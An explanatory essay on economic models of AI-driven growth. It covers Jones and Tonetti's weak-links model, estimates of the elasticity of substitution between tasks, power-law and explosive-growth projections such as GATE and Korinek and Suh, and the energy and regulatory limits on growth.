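If income per person without AI grows by 1.5 percent a year from $85,000 in 2024, it reaches about $92,000 in January 2030. The modest scenario raises that to $94,000, the substantial one to $100,000 and the extreme one to $122,000. The modest scenario is still slightly below the historical trend of 1.9 percent a year.

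The paper's extreme scenario ends too early to support an estimate of income per person in 2050. If GDP kept growing at the scenario's final-year rate of 15.4 percent, income per person would reach about $2.5 million in 2050, after accounting for population growth. If growth instead returned to 1.5 percent in 2030, it would be about $165,000. The fifteenfold difference comes entirely from years that the paper does not model.

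The model's own equations imply that growth would not stay at its final-year rate. Growth is so fast that year because AI is spreading through the steepest part of the S-curve, with the share of work it affects rising from about 17 to 30 percent. That share can't exceed 62 percent in this model. If the extreme scenario's curves continued, AI's contribution to annual TFP growth would peak at about 7 percentage points in 2030, then fall to about 3 points by 2035 and 2 points by 2040. Robots or self-improving AI could keep growth high for longer, so this is not a forecast either. But anyone who projects 15 percent growth to 2050 needs a separate argument for what would sustain it.

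## Modelling acceleration when some tasks stay slow

A projection of GDP per capita to 2050 or 2100 has to allow for AI doing a growing share of the work while people still do the rest. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) is the fullest attempt to model this. In its model, growth speeds up for decades, but slowly, because "weak links", essential tasks that improve slowly, limit total output however fast the other tasks improve.

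Jones makes the case for general readers in the essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), one of the essay's examples is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had gone brittle in the cold. Another is that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Its owner is not 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to compute.

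The computer example is good evidence that a huge improvement in one input can leave the growth rate unchanged. It is weaker evidence about AI, which might also take over decision-making. Jones accepts that growth may speed up for this reason, but argues that the vast majority of weak links would have to be eliminated first.

### What infinitely good machines would be worth

In the model, output combines a fixed list of essential tasks. People or machines can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. A machine can completely replace a person within a task, but one task is a poor substitute for another, so the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1. For example, unlimited architectural drawings don't make up for a missing roof. New technologies are better ways to do old tasks. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with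 a GPS-guided tractor.

To see how much weak links matter, suppose machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. Let F be the output of those tasks, S the output of all the others, and Y total output. With p = (1 − σ)/σ, the model says

Y^(−p) = a × S^(−p) + b × F^(−p)

where a and b measure how important each group is. In a competitive market, the share of costs that goes to the first group, s, equals the last term divided by the whole. When F becomes infinite, that term vanishes and leaves

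new Y^(−p) = (1 − s) × old Y^(−p)

so that

new Y ÷ old Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

At σ = 0.5, the maximum speedup is 1/(1 − s). For example, if one leg of a journey takes a third of the total time (s = 1/3), making that leg instantaneous still leaves two thirds of the travel time, so the whole journey becomes at most 1.5 times as fast.

Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP. Workers receive two thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti attribute half of that to cognitive labour, so s for cognitive labour is one third. The first two rows of the table apply their formula.

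| Gain in GDP from infinite productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | 0.9% | 2.0% | 6.2% |
| Cognitive labour | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| Software, freed inputs reused | 2.9% | 4.1% | 8.4% |
| Cognitive labour, freed inputs reused | 78% | 125% | 406% |

At σ = 0.3, their preferred value, perfect automation of all cognitive work is worth about nine years of growth at 2 percent.

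The last two rows correct for something the formula leaves out. It holds the output of the remaining tasks fixed, so the workers and machines that AI replaces do nothing afterwards. If all of them moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive there as the inputs already in use, S would rise by a factor of 1/(1 − s), and the exponent would become 1/(1 − σ). The formula that Korinek and colleagues use for their scenarios to 2030 allows for this kind of move. A laid-off accountant probably won't make an equally good electrician, so the true gain should lie somewhere between the two versions. But the 19 percent figure clearly depends on displaced workers finding little useful to do. (Jones and Tonetti's simulations of future growth do let firms reassign workers and capital, so this problem affects only the simple formula.)

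According to Conversable Economist, cognitive labour makes up 50 percent of inputs in the published essay, and the gain is also 19 percent. The simple formula gives that gain if σ is 0.2.

### The evidence on σ

No direct estimate of σ across tasks supports the value of 0.3, so Jones and Tonetti rely on estimates of how easily firms substitute capital for labour as a whole. They cite a meta-analysis with a mean estimate of 0.3, one recent study with estimates of 0.4 to 0.5, and another with 0.5 to 0.7. These should be upper bounds on σ, because firms can automate more tasks when wages rise, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute than the tasks themselves are.

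Their other evidence is the share of income that goes to the owners of computers. It rose from about 3.7 percent of private business output to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom, then fell to 3.0 percent, although a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If σ were above 1, computers' share of income should have grown as they became so cheap and plentiful. The falling share is good evidence that σ is below 1, but it doesn't show whether σ is 0.3 or 0.7, which is a large difference. The figures also predate most of the recent spending on AI data centres.

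All this evidence comes from earlier technologies and may not carry over to AI. A better machine does not necessarily change σ, because σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another, regardless of who does them. But firms can redesign a product so that it needs less of the slow task, as builders do when they make parts of a house in a factory. Redesign takes time, so σ may be higher over several decades than over a few years.

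### How much past growth came from automation

The simulations depend on an estimate of how automation has affected growth since 1950. To make it, Jones and Tonetti needed to know what share of tasks machines did in each decade. There are no official statistics on this, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to search the literature.

The tool first listed essential tasks in each sector, such as engine assembly in car making. Each task had to have existed in 1950 and be something people could in principle do. The tool then estimated how much of each task was automated at ten-year intervals, and Jones and Tonetti averaged the answers. For US private business as a whole, the automated share rises from 33 percent in 1950 to 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. Machines therefore took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, compared with 4.2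 percent in the computer industry.

Combining these rates with official productivity data gives a simple breakdown:

TFP growth = growth from people and other sources + capital's share of income × machines' lead

Machines' lead is the number of percentage points a year by which machines improve faster than people at the tasks they do. For private business since 1950, the numbers are

1.2 ≈ −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6

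People and all other sources together therefore contributed about nothing. This is less surprising given that the official data already remove the effect of better education. Jones and Tonetti think a graduate without a computer would probably not be much better at writing essays or inverting matrices today than in 1950.

The breakdown also needs an assumption about which tasks machines take over first. Jones and Tonetti assume that these tasks use at least as much labour as the average remaining task, which makes 3.6 points a lower bound on machines' lead. They justify this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as complex calculation, tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa.

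Switching a task from a person to a machine brings no immediate gain, because a firm switches when the two cost the same. The gain comes as the machine keeps improving. To measure it, Jones and Tonetti calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but taken over no more tasks. The automated tasks would have become so cheap that their share of costs fell almost to zero, and further improvement would hardly have mattered. TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have been at least 87 percent lower.

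The result is sensitive to the inputs, as their robustness checks for private business show.

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, automation rate halved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth from people and other sources, at most (points a year) | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 1.1 |
| Machines' lead, at least (points a year) | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| TFP growth lost by freezing automation, at least | 57% | 87% | 134% | not given |

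A loss of 134 percent means that productivity would have fallen. It also implies that people and other sources were getting worse by 0.9 percent a year, which is hard to believe. Either σ is well below 0.5 or ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation.

The last column is more worrying. If ChatGPT's automation rate is twice the true rate, machines' lead could be as small as 0.1 points, and the method would guarantee a loss of no more than about 3 percent of TFP growth. Jones and Tonetti warned in the January 2026 version that the use of ChatGPT was the key "weak link" in their results. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to get margins of error. That would show whether ChatGPT's answers are consistent, but it would not reveal a steady bias.

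The main estimate in *Past Automation and Future AI* has changed several times. In January, freezing automation removed essentially all TFP growth. At a February seminar, according to Balsinde (2026), automation accounted for around half of past growth. The 87 percent figure comes from version 0.4, dated 29 March. It is safer to conclude that automation was a major source of growth than to rely on any of these estimates.

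### Running the model forward

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. A fixed share of output pays for research, which produces ideas, and ideas improve machines much faster than they improve people. Better machines take over more tasks, output rises, and research spending rises with it. They call this loop a flywheel. Ideas also get harder to find, as in semi-endogenous growth theory, with λ ÷ β set to one third.

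The simulations use two speeds of machine improvement. In the slow simulation, machines' lead starts at 3.6 percentage points a year, as in private business since 1950. In the fast one, it starts at 9.5 percentage points, as if every machine in the economy improved as fast as those in the computer industry. The table gives the results from version 0.4.

| Simulation | Year | Growth per person | Income relative to the 2 percent trend |
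| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 2050 | 2.2% | 1.03 |
| Slow | 2075 | 2.5% | 1.13 |
| Slow | 2100 | 2.9% | 1.35 |
| Fast | 2030 | 6.1% | 1.4 |
| Fast | 2040 | 9.6% | 2.4 |
| Fast | 2050 | – | 7.4 |

In the paper's text, income in the slow simulation is 13 percent above trend in 2060, but this does not fit the paper's growth rates. If growth rises smoothly from 2.0 percent in 2020 to 2.5 percent in 2075, income is about 6 or 7 percent above trend in 2060 and reaches 13 percent around 2075. The table uses the dates that match the growth rates.

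Both simulations start in 2020. The fast one begins with a growth rate of 4.2 percent, but actual US growth per person was about 1.6 percent in 2025. A chart of the fast path should therefore start it in the present, which delays every later date by several years.

The trend line in these simulations continues the historical 2 percent growth, most of which came from automation in this model, so it also doesn't show what income would be without AI. Without any further automation, income would fall well below the line, which means the gain from AI and other new machines is larger than 13 percent.

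The numbers are still changing. In the January version, income was 19 percent above trend in 2060. It is 13 percent above in version 0.4 and 15 percent above in Jones's slides from 1 May 2026. In the fast simulation, the slides raise growth in 2040 from 9.6 to 13.0 percent and income in 2050 from 7.4 to 23.5 times the trend, although growth at the start is only half a percentage point higher. When growth speeds up further growth, small changes in the inputs alter later income so much that multiples this far ahead are nearly meaningless.

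### The last few tasks

What happens in the very long run depends on the tasks that machines find hardest. Jones and Tonetti mention helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. They simulate three possibilities:

- Machines never take over about 3 percent of tasks. Growth rises for a time, then falls towards 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve at those tasks. Almost all income eventually goes to workers, because the automated tasks become practically free.
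- Machines eventually take over every task. Capital then receives all income, and growth explodes.
- The share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Capital's share of income settles at a little over a third, close to its present level.

In the slow simulation, these three paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years, so a chart that ends in 2100 would look nearly the same for all of them. In the fast simulation, they separate well before 2060, and income becomes infinite before that year unless people must always do some essential tasks. Infinite income is a sign that the equations no longer describe an economy, as in models where nothing limits growth.

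For the third possibility, the outcome depends on the strength of the flywheel, which Jones and Tonetti measure with a number Φ. If total output rises by 1 percent, research spending rises by 1 percent too, and the resulting ideas and automation eventually raise income per person by Φ percent. If Φ is above 1, each round of growth more than pays for the next and growth explodes. If it is below 1, growth settles at

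Φ × population growth ÷ (1 − Φ)

Φ is 2.06 in the fast simulation and 0.95 in the slow one. With population growth of 1 percent a year, the formula gives eventual growth of 19 percent in the slow simulation. With the 0.1 percent population growth that the CBO projects for the middle of the century, it gives only 1.9 percent, slightly below today's trend.

The 0.95 is uncertain because it depends on capital's share of income settling at 0.36, while the paper's formula for that share gives 0.41 at its stated inputs. A share of 0.41 would raise Φ to about 1.13 and turn very fast growth into an explosion. Whether the slow simulation falls above or below 1 is therefore not very informative. The difference also matters little in practice this century, because an explosion with Φ so close to 1 would take centuries to arrive.

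### The case for faster automation

Critics who expect faster growth mostly accept in principle that weak links limit growth, but they doubt that people will keep doing the slow tasks for as long as the simulations assume.

The blog Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI and robots will outperform people at whichever of Jones and Tonetti's examples matter for growth, and that growth will reach at least 30 percent by 2040. On this view, σ stops mattering once the weak links no longer involve human labour, though energy and other physical limits would remain. The blog notes that the automation data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI systems that can learn many tasks. Its author expects Jones and Tonetti's model to produce similarly fast growth under these assumptions.

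The disagreement is therefore about dates. The blog's evidence for cognitive work is reasonable, since AI systems have been completing longer and longer tasks. Version 0.4 also gives it some support, reporting that automation has sped up noticeably in the software industry, though it has slowed slightly in private business as a whole since 2000. The evidence for physical work is thinner. The blog argues that general-purpose software has removed the main obstacle to capable robots and that mostly ordinary engineering remains. Jones's counterexample is the self-driving car, which is still spreading more than twenty years after a 2005 desert race for driverless vehicles.

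Coey (2026) makes a more technical critique in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. Coey regards the model as a sensible way to measure past automation but sees nothing in it specific to AI, and suggests several changes to the model, most of which would make it predict faster growth.

One objection is that the model doesn't let researchers concentrate on bottlenecks. It assumes that each new idea improves machines at every task by the same percentage. Real firms have the strongest incentive to work on whatever holds them back, and slow tasks take up more of their spending as other tasks get cheaper. However, firms had the same incentive in the past, so the historical automation rate should already reflect it. The objection works only if AI makes research easier to redirect than it used to be.

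Coey also wants to separate ideas about AI from other ideas. The model has only one stock of ideas, so it can't represent AI that improves itself while the rest of the economy stands still. It also assumes that ideas keep getting harder to find at the historical rate, but AI may change how research works by helping scientists find and combine earlier results. If λ ÷ β rose from one third to one half, Φ in the slow simulation would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4. But research has weak links of its own, including experiments that take a fixed amount of time.

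Another suggestion is to count AI agents as digital workers, whose numbers grow with investment. This would relieve the shortage of human labour that slows growth in the model, but physical tasks would still limit growth if digital workers could do only cognitive ones. The full-automation case already covers digital workers that can do every task, so the suggestion mainly changes when that case begins.

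Coey's last point is that people and machines can do a task together, whereas in the model a person doing a task gets no direct help from machines. An electrician with an AI assistant, for example, is no faster at rewiring a house. If AI does help with the slow tasks, people could get better at them much faster than the assumed 0.5 percent a year, which Jones and Tonetti chose by introspection. In the case where some tasks always need people, this figure sets the final growth rate, so raising it to 2 percent would keep growth at the historical trend for ever.

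Jones and Tonetti can reply that growth takes about 40 years to explode even in their fast simulation, which assumes that machines for nursing, plumbing and construction all improve as quickly as computers have. A simplified calculation that uses only Φ and the initial growth rate gives 23 years. They describe their two simulations as extremes and expect the real path to mix them. They don't deny that growth could explode, and Jones writes in his slides that it could do so "but slowly!"

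According to Balsinde, they see this delay as time to deal with inequality and the dangers of AI. Jones warns that the dangers may come sooner. A chain works only if every link holds, so breaking one is enough to do serious damage. A bad actor with a powerful hacking system could therefore cause harm long before AI makes everyone rich.

### Which assumption moves the result most

Jones and Tonetti give an approximate formula that links Φ to data:

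Φ ≈ (people's improvement rate + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ growth of total output

With 0.5 percent for people's improvement and 3 percent for growth of total output, it gives these values.

| σ | Share of remaining human tasks automated each year | Φ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.85% | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.7% | 1.3 |
| 0.3 | 4.0% | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 4.0% | 2.8 |

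The automation rate, the input that came from ChatGPT, has the largest effect. Raising it from 1.7 to 4 percent, the difference between the slow and fast simulations, strengthens the flywheel as much as raising σ from 0.3 to 0.7 would. A σ of 0.7 is at the top of the published estimates, while software and computers have sustained automation rates of 3 to 4 percent for decades.

Under the 2 percent trend, income reaches $142,000 in 2050. The slow simulation gives about $146,000, while the fast one would give roughly $600,000 if it began in 2024 instead of 2020. Either figure is possible with weak links, so choosing between them requires evidence on how quickly machines are taking over the tasks that people still do, especially physical ones.

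## Drawing explosive growth

The steady US trend is the most recent part of a much longer record in which growth sped up. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy compares the two. World output growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, but only a few hundred more to reach 3 percent. Another tenfold rise would take it to 30 percent, the usual threshold for explosive growth.

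Davidson's colleague David Roodman took estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BCE and fitted them with a power law, here a curve on which growth speeds up as output rises. The curve fits well and reaches infinity by 2047. No economy can produce an infinite amount, but many drawings of explosive growth follow the curve part of the way.

### How a growth equation reaches infinity

In its simplest form, the power law makes the growth rate depend on income, y:

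growth rate of y = c × y^b

If b is 0, growth is constant, as on the US trend line. If b is 1, growth doubles whenever income doubles. If b is 0.5, growth doubles whenever income quadruples.

Call the growth rate g. A 1 percent rise in income raises g by b percent, and income rises at the rate g, so g itself grows at the rate b × g. It follows that the reciprocal, 1/g, falls by exactly b every year:

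1/g after t years = 1/g at the start − b × t

At 2 percent growth, 1/g is 50. It reaches zero after 100 years if b is 0.5, and after 50 years if b is 1. At that moment both growth and income are infinite. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity, and the wait for it is

1 ÷ (b × initial growth rate) years

Income along the way is

y(t) = y(0) × (1 − b × g(0) × t)^(−1/b)

The table starts from $85,000 in 2024, with continuous growth of 2 percent.

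| b | Growth in 2050 | Income in 2050 | Income in 2100 | Income becomes infinite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.0% | $143,000 | $389,000 | never |
| 0.25 | 2.3% | $148,000 | $575,000 | 2224 |
| 0.5 | 2.7% | $155,000 | $1.5 million | 2124 |
| 1 | 4.2% | $177,000 | – | 2074 |

An exploding path looks like ordinary growth for most of its length. With b at 0.5, income in 2050 is only about 9 percent above the constant-growth path. The singularity date is very sensitive to the starting growth rate. If growth begins at 1.5 percent instead of 2, the path in the last row reaches infinity in 2091 instead of 2074.

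The equation reproduces the pattern in the long record. With b at 1, growth takes 3,000 years to climb from 0.03 to 0.3 percent, another 300 years to reach 3 percent and another 30 to reach 30 percent. Extending such a curve from today's world growth of about 3 percent therefore produces explosive growth within decades.

### Two readings of one history

US data since 1870 give no support for a positive b. Income per person has risen about 20-fold over that period. If b were 0.5, growth would have risen about 4.5-fold, from a little under 2 percent to around 8 percent, but it stayed near 2 percent.

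A well-fitting power law has also failed before. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to about two thousand years of world population data, and the curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. The actual population on that day was a little over 8 billion. Birth rates had started falling soon after they published, which they could not have predicted from the earlier data.

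Regular national accounts began only in the twentieth century, so most estimates of ancient output are a guess at population multiplied by a guess at income per person, usually not far above subsistence. If output at one end of a 5,000-year period is wrong by a factor of two, average annual growth over the period is wrong by 0.014 percentage points, almost half of a growth rate of 0.03 percent.

Errors of this size can't explain the acceleration. At 3 percent a year, output would multiply almost 7 trillion times in a thousand years, so growth must have been far slower for most of history. But the errors do make the shape of the rise uncertain. A smooth power law could fit data this rough, but so could two jumps, one after the start of farming and one after the Industrial Revolution. Only the power law implies that another jump is due by a particular date.

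Davidson gives more weight to the recent record for the near future, because its data are better, and more to the long record for distant dates. He points out that constant growth needs explaining too. In most theories that try to account for technological progress, growth stays constant only if some parameter has exactly the right value. A slightly higher value eventually makes growth explode, and a slightly lower one makes it fade. Extrapolating either record requires a reason to think that the cause of its growth pattern will continue.

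### The loop that falling birth rates broke

Davidson explains both records with a feedback loop between ideas and people. For most of history, a society that produced more could feed more children. More people had more ideas, which raised output again. The loop broke around 1880, as people in richer societies began to have fewer children. Growth stopped accelerating soon afterwards, but it did not collapse, because the number of researchers kept rising.

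Such a loop produces a power law. In semi-endogenous growth theory, the growth rate of technology, A, is proportional to R^λ ÷ A^β, where R is the number of researchers. If each 1 percent rise in A eventually raises R by k percent, then

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λk − β)

This is the earlier power law with b = λk − β, so growth accelerates if λk is greater than β. Once higher output stopped increasing the population, k fell to zero or below and b became negative.

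AI could make k positive again, because a richer society can buy more AI researchers. If AI can replace human labour very effectively in both research and production, Davidson expects by default that growth would then accelerate as it did before 1880.

The second half of that condition requires k to exceed 3 when λ ÷ β is one third, the value in Jones and Tonetti's simulations. As a rough guide, suppose that AI does all research and the economy spends a constant share of output on it at a constant price per AI researcher. Research effort then rises in line with output. A 1 percent rise in TFP eventually raises output by (1 ÷ labour share) percent, so k is about 1.7 at a labour share of 0.6. k exceeds 3 when the labour share falls below one third.

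On these assumptions, explosive growth would require automating both research and much of ordinary production. Cheaper AI would make this condition easier to meet, while slow tasks within research would make it harder.

### What the published paths assume

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, get very fast growth without any feedback from ideas. Once machines can do every task, labour is no longer scarce and output is simply proportional to capital. The growth rate then depends on how much each unit of capital produces and how willing people are to save:

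growth = (A − ρ − δ) ÷ η = (0.50 − 0.04 − 0.10) ÷ 2 = 18 percent

Here A is the yearly output of one unit of capital, ρ is impatience, δ is the share of capital that wears out each year, and η measures how strongly people dislike postponing consumption. The same model gives about 2 percent growth if firms keep automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year and never finish.

None of the four numbers in the formula comes from evidence about AI. With A at 0.4 instead of 0.5, growth would be 13 percent, and with A at 0.3 it would be 8 percent. Growth of 18 percent also requires the economy to invest 56 percent of its output, more than twice the share the United States invests now. If people invested 30 percent, growth would be 5 percent (0.30 × 0.50 − 0.10), even if machines did all the work. Saving 56 percent is rational in the model because capital earns a very high return. But wages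 have collapsed by then, so most of the saving would have to come from people who own capital.

The general mechanism doesn't depend on these numbers. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews several families of models and treats machines that can produce more machines as a robust source of dramatic change, even if people still do all the research.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the transition in more detail. In the model, a planner decides how much to invest in computing power and in research on chips and algorithms to maximise people's consumption. More computing power lets AI do a larger share of tasks, first through training and then by running "digital workers", and the higher output pays for more investment. According to Cunningham, world output is growing by 30 percent a year by 2035 on the default settings.

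Growth rises sharply well before AI can do every task. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report growth of over 20 percent once AI can do 30 percent of tasks, and over 30 percent once it can do about 50 to 70 percent. They then added three constraints that slow growth: developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how much AI will be able to automate, and workers who lose their tasks never move to others. With these constraints, growth was still 12 percent when 40 percent of tasks were automated, and explosive around full automation.

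This robustness depends partly on how easily one task can replace another. GATE's default setting corresponds to a σ of about 0.6, twice the value that Jones and Tonetti prefer. Potlogea and Ho say, however, that growth usually still accelerates with much tighter bottlenecks. In the model, software can also replace people in every task without robots.

GATE's early years are clearly wrong. It projects growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. Its recommended investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. Potlogea and Ho list possible reasons why actual investment is so much lower, from regulation to uncertainty about robotics, but can't identify the main one. Ege Erdil, the lead author, does not expect 30 percent growth in the United States within ten years, and wrote in a comment that Cunningham quotes, "My timelines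 for that kind of growth are longer." GATE is useful for showing how investment and automation reinforce each other, but its dates should not go on a chart unaltered.

Neither GATE nor Korinek and Suh's main model lets AI speed up technology in general, so growth eventually levels off in both. GATE's technical paper, *GATE* (2025), explains that adding such progress would often make growth hyperbolic, meaning that it heads for a singularity. This is because better technology in a fully automated economy raises the growth rate and not just the level of income. In the formula for 18 percent growth, for example, if A rose by 1 percent a year for 20 years, from 0.50 to 0.61, growth would rise from 18 to 23.5 percent.

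*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this feedback. Research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research. Growth explodes if these two loops together are stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, AI does all software research but automates only 5 percent of other sectors, and a singularity arrives within six years.

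A singularity within six years would have to start in a sector that is already growing very fast. By the formula for the waiting time, an economy growing at 2 percent a year would need a b of about 8 to reach one in that time, while a technology improving at a continuous rate of 100 percent a year would need only 0.17. The result therefore depends on how far rapid progress in software spreads to the rest of the economy.

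Anton Korinek co-authored this paper, the 18 percent model and the scenarios to 2030. He and his colleagues found that faster research had little effect in those scenarios, partly because they left out some of this feedback. The results differ so much because the models were built to answer different questions.

At the slow end, *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds AI to a well-known model of the climate and the economy. Without AI, growth of world income per person falls to 1.8 percent by 2100. If AI has effects like those of an industrial revolution, growth reaches 4.1 percent. Ye, Tol and Wang call this explosive, though it is far below the 30 percent threshold.

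| Model | Main assumption | Does AI speed up technology in general? | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ye and colleagues, high case | AI has effects like an industrial revolution | Yes | 4.1% per person in 2100 |
| Korinek and Suh | Machines can do every task within 5 or 20 years | No | 18%, then steady |
| *GATE*, default settings | More computing power automates more tasks | No | 30% by 2035 |
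| Davidson and colleagues | AI does all software research and automates 5% of other sectors | Yes | Singularity within six years |

### A ramp from 2 to 18 percent

To put one of these results on a chart, the author has to decide how growth gets from its present rate to the new one. Suppose that US income per person grows by 2 percent in 2025 and 2026. From 2027 the growth rate rises by 0.8 points each year, reaching 18 percent in 2046, and then stays there. The twenty years of rising growth multiply income by

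1.028 × 1.036 × 1.044 × … × 1.18 = 7.1

Adding the two years before the ramp and the four after it gives

1.02² × 7.1 × 1.18⁴ = 14.3

Income would reach about $1.2 million in 2050, more than eight times the 2 percent trend. The next table changes the timing.

| Path | Income in 2050 (2024 = 1) | In dollars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% throughout | 1.7 | $142,000 |
| Twenty-year ramp from 2037 | 3.7 | $315,000 |
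| Twenty-year ramp from 2032 | 6.9 | $588,000 |
| Twenty-year ramp from 2027 | 14.3 | $1.2 million |
| Five-year ramp from 2027 | 42 | $3.5 million |
| 18% at once from 2027 | 55 | $4.7 million |

In every row but the first, the economy ends up growing at 18 percent, but incomes in 2050 differ by a factor of 15 across these rows. A five-year delay roughly halves income in 2050. For a date as near as 2050, the timing of automation matters at least as much as the final growth rate.

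Drawing the ramp as a single average rate would also mislead. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) charts world GDP per capita to 2050 under five futures, from modest growth to human extinction, and gives each path the average growth rate that its source implies. For the ramp from 2027, the average from 2024 to 2050 is 10.8 percent a year. A path with that constant rate reaches the same income as the ramp in 2050, but in 2037 it is at $322,000 instead of $182,000. If observers compared early data with the averaged line, the scenario would seem to be failing even if it was on course.

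### What could hold growth down

The most familiar objection is that ideas get harder to find. AI could overcome this if the number of AI researchers grew fast enough, but research has bottlenecks of its own. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds of progress that the loop needs. Efficiency gains let the same hardware run more AI researchers. Capability gains let AI do a larger share, α, of research tasks, while people do the rest. Even with unlimited computing power, research capacity can't exceed

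L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where L is human research labour. At σ = 0.5, automating 90 percent of tasks raises the limit to 100 times what people could do alone, and automating 99 percent raises it to 10,000 times. At σ = 0.3, the limits are about 27 and 720 times. So research could speed up enormously before people dropped out of it altogether, but more computing power at a fixed α eventually stops helping. Capability without efficiency also fails, because efficiency gains do for AI researchers what population growth does for human ones.

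Some research also takes time that extra researchers can't shorten, such as a trial that follows patients for five years. Even AI training has steps that must happen in order, and the GATE paper cites work suggesting that delays in moving data could severely limit training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 calculations. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough, but nobody has yet shown that it would do so in laboratory work, clinical trials and factory building.

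Energy and materials are a more direct limit. O'Neill and colleagues, who argue against pursuing GDP growth in rich countries, stress that economic activity is tightly coupled to both. They expect any efficiency gains to be small compared with the growth in output. Even if energy use per dollar fell by 3 percent a year, the ramp from 2027 would need 6.5 times as much energy per person by 2050. Growth of 18 percent would then require energy supply to double about every five years. If the whole world grew at that rate, in less than 70 years it would be using as much energy as the Earth receives from sunlight.

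Until then, energy is mainly a matter of investment and pollution. In Ye and colleagues' high case, weak climate policy leads to 4.2°C of warming by 2100, and climate costs cancel about a quarter of the economic gains from AI. With the best carbon tax, they cancel only about 1 percent. But those results are for 4 percent growth and don't show that 18 percent would be manageable.

Governments could also reserve some jobs for people by law, and Korinek and Suh give priests and judges as examples. The evidence so far concerns much smaller effects. Cunningham summarises a 2025 estimate by economists at the International Monetary Fund that regulation could reduce Europe's productivity gains from AI by over 30 percent if it halved AI exposure in the work it covers. Losing 30 percent of the extra growth in the 18 percent case would still leave growth of about 13 percent. Rules that reserved an essential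 task for people in every country could slow growth much more, because that task would eventually limit all the others. But countries that expected such rules to make them fall behind would have a strong reason not to adopt them.

Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu weighed nine such objections in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. They argue mainly that investment can increase the number of AI workers far faster than the human population can grow. As Potlogea and Ho explain, this could be enough for explosive growth even if doubling all inputs only doubles output. Erdil and Besiroglu thought most of the objections unlikely to be decisive, but left open how strictly governments would regulate AI, how tight the physical bottlenecks would be and how fast automation would happen. These three inputs also change the curves above the most.

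### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus asked in 2021 whether economic data show a singularity approaching. If computing can easily replace other inputs, its share of the economy should grow as it gets cheaper. Capital's share of income should also rise towards 100 percent, and productivity growth should speed up. Nordhaus found that the data as a whole did not fit this pattern and concluded that a singularity was not near. Jones and Tonetti report that computers' share of income has fallen since the dot-com boom, which supports the same conclusion.

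The tests are good evidence that ordinary computing was not leading to explosive growth. They are weaker evidence about AI that could do most human work, since such a technology would have little effect on the data before it existed. The tests could also be late to detect an acceleration. With b at 0.5, growth rises only from 2.0 to 2.7 percent between 2024 and 2050, an increase that normal economic fluctuations could easily hide.

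### Where to stop the curve

An equation that gives infinite income has left out whatever would stop growth first, and its predictions usually become unbelievable well before the singularity. On the path with b = 1, income doubles after 25 years and again after another 12.5. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the twentieth takes 25 minutes.

The early part of a growth curve can be accurate even if the curve later reaches absurd values. Constant growth eventually reaches them too, since 2 percent a year for 2,000 years would multiply income by more than 10^17. A chart of either kind of growth therefore needs a stopping point and a justification for it.

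One option is to cap the growth rate. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* argues that after full automation, the slowest-growing essential input would be physical capital, such as computers and robots, and that output would grow at the same rate. If the stock of machines needs at least T years to double, growth can't stay above

2^(1/T) − 1

a year. This is 41 percent for a doubling time of two years, 15 percent for five and 7 percent for ten. Suppose that growth on the path with b at 1 can't exceed a continuous rate of 10 percent, which means doubling about every seven years. The path reaches the cap in 2064, with income at $425,000. In 2074, when the uncapped equation gives infinity, income is about $1.2 million.

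Income can rise forever even if its growth rate is capped. To limit the level of income, the model must include an input in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. When Korinek and Suh add such an input, growth eventually stops even with full automation. As capital accumulates while the supply of land and minerals stays the same, the return on capital falls until further investment is no longer worthwhile.

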